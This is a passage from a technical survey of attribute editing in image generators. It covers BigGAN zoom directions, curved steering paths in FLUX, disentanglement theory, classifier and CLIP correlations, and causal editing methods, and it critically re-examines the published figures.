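But z₁ lies on the line that starts at z, so the argument shows only that F stays the same along each line. The path from each starting code is therefore straight, but different starting codes could still have different directions.

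### Zoom directions from the first layer's weights

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" Without Optimization*, compute similar directions without any training. BigGAN's first layer turns part of the code into a 4 × 4 grid of activations, Az + b. Because this grid already has a left and a right, shifting it by one cell should move the finished picture's content by about a quarter of its width. If the matrix P performs the shift on the grid, the task is to find the step q that minimises the average of

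‖D(A(z + q) + b − P(Az + b))‖²

The diagonal matrix D gives zero weight to cells that the shift leaves empty. Random codes average zero, so the terms that multiply z by q cancel out. What remains is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

q = (AᵀD²A)⁻¹AᵀD²(P − I)b

Here b is the grid that the layer produces for the average code, and (P − I)b is the change that the shift would make to it. q is the step that comes closest to producing this change. The method depends on the average grid having some layout, such as an object in the middle, because if all its cells were the same, shifting them would change nothing and q would be zero.

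For zoom, P enlarges the grid instead of shifting it. Measured with an object detector, these directions changed the size and position of objects about as much as the learned ones did. Learning one direction took 40 minutes, and the formula is about 10,000 times faster.

Long straight walks eventually distort the picture with this method too, probably because they make the code longer than almost any code in training. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues therefore also walk along a circle around the origin, which keeps the code's length constant and ends at a code that points entirely along the chosen direction. In their examples, this endpoint produced a plausible, strongly zoomed picture.

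However, the zoom also moved the object along the way. BigGAN generates small Labradors almost anywhere in the picture but large ones near the middle, so enlarging a dog tends to centre it. (The next section discusses such links between attributes.) The circular walk adds to the problem, because turning the code towards one direction shrinks its components along all the others.

Their remedy is a smaller circle on which only two components change, the one for zoom and the one with the weakest effect on the first layer. With this walk, the average sideways movement was 0.01 of the picture's width, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for three other walks. The dog also grew less, to 76% of the picture's area instead of 80% to 85%. The researchers chose the test categories because size and position were strongly linked in them, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

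### Separating two ends is not the same as passing through the middle

A flat boundary can separate young faces from old ones even if middle-aged faces don't lie on the straight line between them.

Suppose a layer represents age along a quarter of a circle with radius 1. Young is at (1, 0), old at (0, 1), and middle age halfway along the arc at (0.71, 0.71). The second coordinate minus the first rises steadily from −1 to 1, so a linear formula can put every face in order of age. But the midpoint of the straight line from young to old is (0.5, 0.5). Its distance from the point for middle age is

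√(0.21² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.29

The gap is only 0.03 for an arc of 30° instead of 90°, so a fixed direction can work well for small edits and fail for large ones.

The effect on the picture depends on the later layers. If the next layer rescales every vector to the same length, (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the error at the midpoint disappears. The angle would still change unevenly, reaching 18° instead of 22.5° a quarter of the way along the line.

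*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, makes the same point with a helix, (t, cos t, sin t). The first coordinate equals t, but the path winds around an axis. A straight line from the point at t = 0 to the point at t = π crosses that axis at its midpoint, where it is a full radius away from the helix.

A direction can also be straight within one kind of picture but differ between kinds. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, studied 46 networks that turn images into vectors. They looked for a consistent direction from "two" to "three" in pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They found one within each kind of picture in every case, but a direction from one kind matched the change in another better than chance in only 47% of cases. These networks recognise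 images rather than generate them, but the result is a reason to test a generator's directions on more than one type of subject.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) places two classes of artificial data on a curved surface in 512 dimensions and varies the curvature and the step size. It reports that a curved path beats a straight one when the curvature is high, and that the difference grows with larger steps. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) attributes the side effects of linear steering in general to the assumption of flat geometry. That claim is too broad for image generators, where attributes that occur together in the training photographs can cause side effects even on a straight path.

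### Five levels of one concept in FLUX

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (October 2026) looked for such bends in FLUX.1 in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They described each concept with five ordered prompts, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five pictures from the same noise. They then recorded what block 18 added to each of the 4,096 image tokens. The block matters, because when they removed this whole contribution, the pictures no longer followed the attribute in the prompt.

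If the path were straight, the three middle levels would lie on the line from the first level to the last. A score ρ measures how far each middle level is from that line. It is 0 if the step from the first level to the middle one runs along the line, and 1 if the step is perpendicular to it. For every concept and middle level, ρ was above 0.4, and it was usually above 0.7.

Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30% of a typical step lies along the line, but this seems to be a slip. They call ρ a "residual norm", which suggests a ratio of lengths. If so, the figure should be √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71, or 71%, by Pythagoras' theorem. The bend is still large. For comparison, ρ would be 0.38 at the middle of the quarter circle above and 0.71 at the middle of a half circle.

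Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a learned curve. One small network, e, turns a token's activations x into a single number for its position on the curve. Another, γ, turns a position back into activations, with a separate function for each of the 3,072 channels. The edit moves the position by α:

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If γ is a straight line, the edit becomes x + αv, a step along the usual fixed direction. Training makes differences along the curve match the differences between the five levels, and penalises positions that are in the wrong order.

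The table compares the curve with a straight direction fitted to the same pictures. Directional CLIP is the cosine between the change in the picture and the change in the description, so higher is better. In the last row, both methods were trained on only the first three levels and tested on all five.

| Model | Directional CLIP, straight | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, straight | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
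| FLUX.1-schnell, one step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, four steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, levels 4 and 5 unseen | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

In the example pictures, the linear direction left hair straight for most of the range and then suddenly made it curly, while the curve passed through wavy hair. The curve learned from one-step pictures also worked in the other two settings without retraining. FID compares the edited pictures with pictures made from the five prompts, so it measures how closely a method's edits resemble the prompted pictures rather than realism in general.

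Curvature may not explain all of the improvement. A straight path should do worst in the middle and catch up at the end. Averaging the published scores of the ten concepts for one-step FLUX.1-schnell shows a different pattern:

| Directional CLIP | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Curve | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The difference is largest at the last level, possibly because the straight direction adds the same vector to every token, whereas KANSteer computes each token's position separately. KANSteer could change the hair a lot and the wall behind it very little, which would help even on a straight path. A fairer comparison would let the straight direction use a different step size for each token.

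The test with unseen levels has a similar problem. Outside the range the curve was fitted on, each of its channels follows the same simple function multiplied by its own weight. All channels change in fixed proportion there, so the path is straight. The curve's better scores on unseen levels can't come from bending correctly there, though it may have left the fitted range in a better direction.

### Do the five prompts describe a single attribute?

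The result also depends on what the prompts mean. Nobody knows whether "slightly wavy" is a quarter of the way from straight to coily. Uneven spacing alone would not bend the path, because the points would still lie on a line, but it would affect how smoothly an edit seems to progress. Ezra and colleagues found that their FreeSliders method needed a correction for this kind of unevenness in ordinary two-prompt edits.

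A more serious difficulty arises if the levels differ in several attributes. One of the concepts runs from sobbing through frowning, neutral and smiling to laughing. Sobbing and laughing faces often have open mouths, and neutral faces don't. Suppose the model has one straight direction for happiness and another for opening the mouth:

- sobbing: (−2, 1)
- neutral: (0, 0)
- laughing: (2, 1)

The straight line from sobbing to laughing passes through (0, 1), a neutral expression with an open mouth, and misses the neutral face. A path from sobbing to laughing through the neutral face therefore bends, even though both attributes are linear. Other lists of levels mix attributes more obviously. The list for a burning tree is green, wilting, burning, charred and ashen, and the list for a butterfly starts with a caterpillar and a chrysalis.

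Each phrase may also add details of its own, such as a typical age or hairstyle for people with coily hair. These would move the level off the line in a direction unrelated to the other levels, raising ρ even if the levels formed no smooth curve. On pictures from new noise, the learned curve fit the levels better than the best straight line did, but it still left 47% of the variation between levels unexplained, compared with 62% for the line.

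Butt and colleagues give good evidence that a single direction works poorly for moving through these particular lists of prompts. It is still unclear whether one attribute, changed by itself, follows a curve. Attributes with a physical scale, such as head angle, would test this better. An experimenter could measure the angle in each generated picture, choose pictures at equal intervals, and check that expression and lighting stayed the same.

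### Why the evidence from h-space looked different

Kwon and colleagues listed linearity among the properties of h-space. Zhang and colleagues later reported that their own directions were also linear, using example images as evidence.

The h-space experiments changed the bottleneck activations of U-Nets trained on one kind of picture, while Butt and colleagues looked at one block of a transformer trained on many kinds of pictures. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. By that standard, the two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and layers.

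The tests also measured different things. Kwon and colleagues checked whether moving further along a line strengthens an edit, which can happen even if the line leaves the model's own path. On the quarter circle, every step along the straight line still makes the face older. They did not compare the half-strength smile with the activations of a face that was already half smiling. Their edits also covered a shorter range than the one from sobbing to laughing, and a short stretch of a curve is hard to distinguish from a line. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) accordingly describes their finding as "local linearity".

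## Why does changing one attribute so often change another?

Side effects can appear even on a short, straight path, and they have at least four causes. The two attributes may occur together in the training images. The images may also not determine which axes the model should keep separate. The classifier or CLIP model that guides or scores the edit may confuse the attributes. One attribute may also depend on the other in the real world, as grey hair depends on age.

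### Attributes that occur together in the training images

In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025) used PPE, a text-guided editor for StyleGAN2, to add bangs to men's faces. They chose this edit because bangs are far more common on women in CelebA-HQ. The edit added bangs, but it also added traces of make-up and made the men look like different people. On women's faces, the same edit made the make-up heavier.

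PPE computes its edit in W+ and applies it to all 18 layers. Its training penalises the overall length of the edit, which still allows small changes everywhere. Shabrina and colleagues use a fixed mask, though they call it a sparsity constraint, to set the edit to zero except in layers 4 to 7 (counting from 0). These layers mostly control hairstyle and medium-sized facial features. In their example pictures, the bangs remained, while the make-up and the change of identity largely disappeared.

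The measurements add little evidence beyond the pictures. The L1 size of the edit fell from 0.152 to 0.041, or 27% of the original, which is close to the 22% that would remain if an edit were spread evenly across 18 layers and only four were kept. The reported change in gender and make-up fell to almost zero because Shabrina and colleagues measured it in the layers that the mask had locked. A face recognition network would have been a better test. The mask also can't separate bangs from other attributes that depend on the same four layers.

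This experiment did not vary the training images, so it can't prove that they caused the side effects. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) did vary the images in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They trained 4,260 models on images with known properties and controlled how strongly two of the properties were correlated. Most of the models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. In one test, large objects tended to appear at certain viewing angles. Among 180 models, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size and angle in two of its coordinates.

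Träuble and colleagues also prove that this mixing is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their example is height and foot length. Suppose a model draws its latent coordinates independently, and one coordinate controls only height while another controls only foot length. The model would then generate tall people with tiny feet much more often than they occur in the data. A model that matches the data exactly must therefore mix the two properties, for example like this:

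- height = a
- foot length = 0.8a + 0.6b

If a and b are independent with variance 1, height and foot length also have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Raising a by 1 increases both height and foot length, but lowering b by 1.33 at the same time keeps foot length constant. So height can still have a separate direction, even though the proof rules out separate coordinates. This combined step is 1.67 units long instead of 1, so repeating it leads sooner to codes that are rare in training.

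The proof applies to spaces with a fixed, independent distribution, such as a GAN's Z, but not directly to W. Träuble and colleagues could correct the mixed coordinates with a few labels after training, or reduce the mixing by training on pairs of images that shared some properties.

Diffusion models have the same problem. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) explains that they learn the correlations between images and prompts or other conditions, including any accidental ones. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) gives the example of changing an object's material to wood, which may also turn it brown.

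### Images alone do not determine the axes

Even with balanced training data, a model might not learn a separate axis for each attribute. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can reliably find such axes from images alone without further assumptions.

A two-dimensional Gaussian shows why. Suppose z₁ controls the pose of a head and z₂ controls the lighting, and both are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

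- u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2
- u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

The probability density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre, and u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so the new coordinates are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. A generator that takes u, rotates it back to z and then draws the picture produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. But changing u₁ alone changes both the pose and the lighting. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which pair of axes the generator uses.

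The theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose joint density is p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which

- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero almost everywhere, for every i and j.

The second condition means that every new coordinate depends on every old one. The distribution does not have to be Gaussian. If the factors are spread evenly over a square, for example, one can convert each coordinate into a Gaussian, rotate the result, and convert back.

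Even after the rotation in the Gaussian example, moving along (1, −1) in the u coordinates changes only the pose. As in Z, PCA on the codes can't find this direction, but a method that uses pose labels could. If f is curved, changing only the pose might require a curved path.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also considers all possible data sets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to separate axes. Extra information can favour z over u in several ways:

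- **Architecture.** The axes of S belong to particular feature maps, so they can't be rotated as freely as the axes of W.
- **Labels.** If some pictures have labels for pose, z₁ predicts the labels better than u₁ does.
- **Known interventions.** If two pictures differ only in lighting, only z₂ changes between them, but both u₁ and u₂ change. A method that prefers to change as few coordinates as possible will choose z.

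Locatello and colleagues tested six methods designed to encourage disentanglement by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels.

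Chance also affects how well more recent diffusion autoencoders separate attributes. These models compress a picture into a few numbers and use a diffusion model to rebuild it. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained a small one 25 times on pictures of simple coloured objects, changing only the random seeds. In about half of the runs, the model learned to rebuild the pictures first and to separate their attributes later. In the others, it improved at both more gradually and usually ended up separating the attributes better. Final picture quality was similar in both groups.

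When Rasal and colleagues trained the image compressor for longer, the two groups merged into a continuum. Final DCI disentanglement scores still ranged from 0.634 to 0.951 across 25 runs, so models that reconstruct the same images about equally well can organise their codes very differently.

Rasal and colleagues suspected that skip connections let the U-Net rebuild a picture without relying on the encoder's numbers. They weakened these connections at the start of training, introduced the full range of noise levels gradually, weighted the noise levels differently, and used a new encoder. Together, these changes raised the average DCI score over ten runs from 0.828 to 0.926 and reduced the standard deviation from 0.099 to 0.043. The new weighting alone raised the average to 0.932, with a standard deviation of 0.077, so the other changes mainly made the results more consistent. On a third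 data set, MPI3D-toy, the full method scored slightly below the original model when both used ten numbers (0.602 against 0.627).

### Classifiers and CLIP have correlations of their own

A classifier can create an apparent side effect or hide a real one. Suppose it computes an age score as

0.7 × wrinkles + 0.3 × grey hair

Turning the hair completely grey raises the score by 0.3, even if the face looks no older otherwise. Under Attribute Dependency, this would count as a change in age. An ageing edit could also score better by adding grey hair, the risk already raised for InterFaceGAN's directions. One could check for this by recolouring the hair in photographs with an ordinary image editor and measuring how much the age score changes.

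In medical images, a classifier's errors can be hard to separate from the generator's. *Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) used a diffusion model to add pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to chest X-rays. A classifier scored 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart. Limiting changes in these scores reduced the median drift from 0.46 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the limit, findings more strongly associated with effusion tended to drift more.

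Correlations in the training data would produce this pattern. But Zhou used the same classifier to measure both the association and the drift. If the classifier sometimes mistakes fluid around the lungs for fluid inside them, both measurements will be high, even if the edit adds only the intended fluid. The classifier also guided the edits, so some of the improvement may reflect how well the editor learned to produce the classifier's target output.

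Zhou reports that the limit hardly affected progress towards the target. The rank correlation was 0.88 with the limit and 0.90 without it, but this measures how steadily effusion increases, not by how much. The limited edits may have caused less drift partly because they were smaller. Separately, two radiology trainees ranked the edited X-rays by severity. Their ranking matched the intended order better with the limit than without it (0.61 against 0.47, where 1 is perfect), but this doesn't measure side effects.

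CLIP is another possible source of unwanted links, since many methods use it to find or score directions. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) compares how people, CLIP's text encoder and Stable Diffusion's U-Net relate attributes to one another. The comparison uses people's ratings of 1,000 nouns on 229 attributes. A bear, for example, might score 5 out of 5 for "dangerous" and 1 for "lightweight".

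For each attribute, they trained a linear probe to predict the human ratings from the model's activations when the prompt was just the noun. They then measured the cosine between each pair of attributes, once using the probes' weights and once using the human ratings. They counted a pair as entangled if its cosine was unusually high or low compared with those from shuffled numbers.

| Part of the model | Entangled only in human ratings | Entangled only in the model | Same result in both |
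|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 31.5% | 3.7% | 64.8% |
| U-Net bottleneck | 19.0% | 10.1% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 4.0% | 20.2% | 75.8% |

At face value, the evidence suggests that CLIP's text encoder links fewer attributes than people do, and that more links appear as the U-Net turns the text into an image. If so, CLIP is unlikely to cause most unintended attribute changes.

However, differences in the number of entries per vector could produce much of this pattern. Random vectors with more entries tend to have cosines closer to zero, so the threshold for counting two attributes as entangled is lower. The threshold is about 0.15 for the CLIP probes, which had about 120 entries, about 0.05 for the human ratings, which had 1,000, and about 0.04 for the output probes, which had between 1,550 and 1,950. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore count as entangled in the human ratings and the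 U-Net output, but not in CLIP. Using the same number of entries throughout would make the comparison fairer.

The study also compares different objects rather than edits to the same object. It can show that "dangerous" and "heavy" have similar probe weights across nouns, but not whether making one bear look more dangerous also makes it look heavier. It doesn't test CLIP's image encoder, which many editing methods and scores rely on.

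### Some attributes depend on each other in the world

Sometimes the second attribute should change too. When a person ages, their hair tends to turn grey, but dyeing someone's hair grey doesn't make them older. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't show which attribute affects the other. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) similarly argues that prompts in text-guided editing don't specify what causes what, so the model relies on correlations from its training data.

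A structural causal model supplies the missing information. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with a formula for each attribute:

attribute = f(its direct causes) + individual variation

Suppose the percentage of grey hair is 2 × (age − 30) plus individual variation. A 40-year-old would typically have 20% grey hair, so one with 35% has an individual variation of 15. Changing this person's age to 60 keeps the 15 and recomputes the hair as 2 × 30 + 15 = 75%. Setting the hair directly to 75% replaces the formula for hair and leaves the age at 40. Causal researchers call these edits interventions and write them as do(age = 60) and do(grey = 75%).

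*Causal-Adapter* (2026) applies this idea to text-to-image diffusion models without changing their weights. It computes the new attribute values from the causal model. A small added network then passes these values to the diffusion model, which redraws the picture starting from the noise recovered from the original. Each attribute has its own token embedding, and a training loss pushes the embeddings of different attributes apart.

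The clearest test uses drawings of a pendulum and a light that casts its shadow. The light's position and the pendulum's angle both affect the shadow, but they don't affect each other. Moving the light should therefore change the shadow and leave the pendulum alone. These are the average errors after moving the light:

| Property | No causal graph | Wrong graph | Correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|
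| Light position | 0.173 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Pendulum angle | 0.183 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Shadow length | 0.235 | 0.104 | 0.051 |
| Shadow position | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Without a graph, moving the light sometimes moved the pendulum too. Even the wrong graph removed most of the errors, so much of the improvement didn't depend on every arrow being correct. The correct graph helped most with the shadow's length, where it halved the remaining error.

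The evidence for faces is weaker. In one example, the full model added a beard to a woman without changing her other features, while a version without the token embeddings and the additional loss also gave her typically male facial features. The full model's images were much more realistic than those of three older causal generators, with an FID of 8.2 compared with 27.9 for the best of them. But it did slightly worse than all three on a score for leaving other attributes alone (0.310 against 0.299 to 0.305, where lower is better). Restricting the edit to relevant parts of the image improved this score to 0.301.

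Causal dependence changes what a disentanglement score should reward. Attribute Dependency penalises every change in another attribute, so a light that moved without its shadow would score better than one whose shadow moved correctly. A causal version could instead average

|actual change − expected change| / σ

The expected change would be zero for the edited attribute's causes and for unrelated attributes. The causal model would give the expected change for the edited attribute's effects. If ageing a face should increase hair greyness by 0.8σ, an edit that does so would have an error of 0, while one that leaves the hair brown would have an error of 0.8. Attribute Dependency reverses these scores. The two measures are the same if no attribute affects another.

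The better measure depends on the purpose of the edit. Zhou distinguishes simulation, which should reproduce how findings occur together, from control, which should change one finding and hold the others fixed. A realistic portrait of someone in old age requires simulation, while testing whether an age classifier relies on grey hair requires control, even if the resulting face is unusual.

The boundaries between attributes can also be unclear. When *Omni-Attribute* (2025) transferred Vincent van Gogh's identity to new pictures, they usually kept his hairstyle too. The paper leaves open whether hairstyle is part of a person's identity, so keeping it could be either correct or a side effect.

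A causal score also needs a reliable causal model. *Causal-Adapter* is normally given the arrows and learns the formulas from labelled examples. It can also learn the arrows, and it came close to the correct graph for the pendulum, but the correct graph is rarely known for photographs of people. If older people in a data set wear glasses more often because of how the photographs were collected, a model with an arrow from age to glasses will represent that pattern as an effect of ageing. An edit that makes someone look older would then score higher if it also added glasses.
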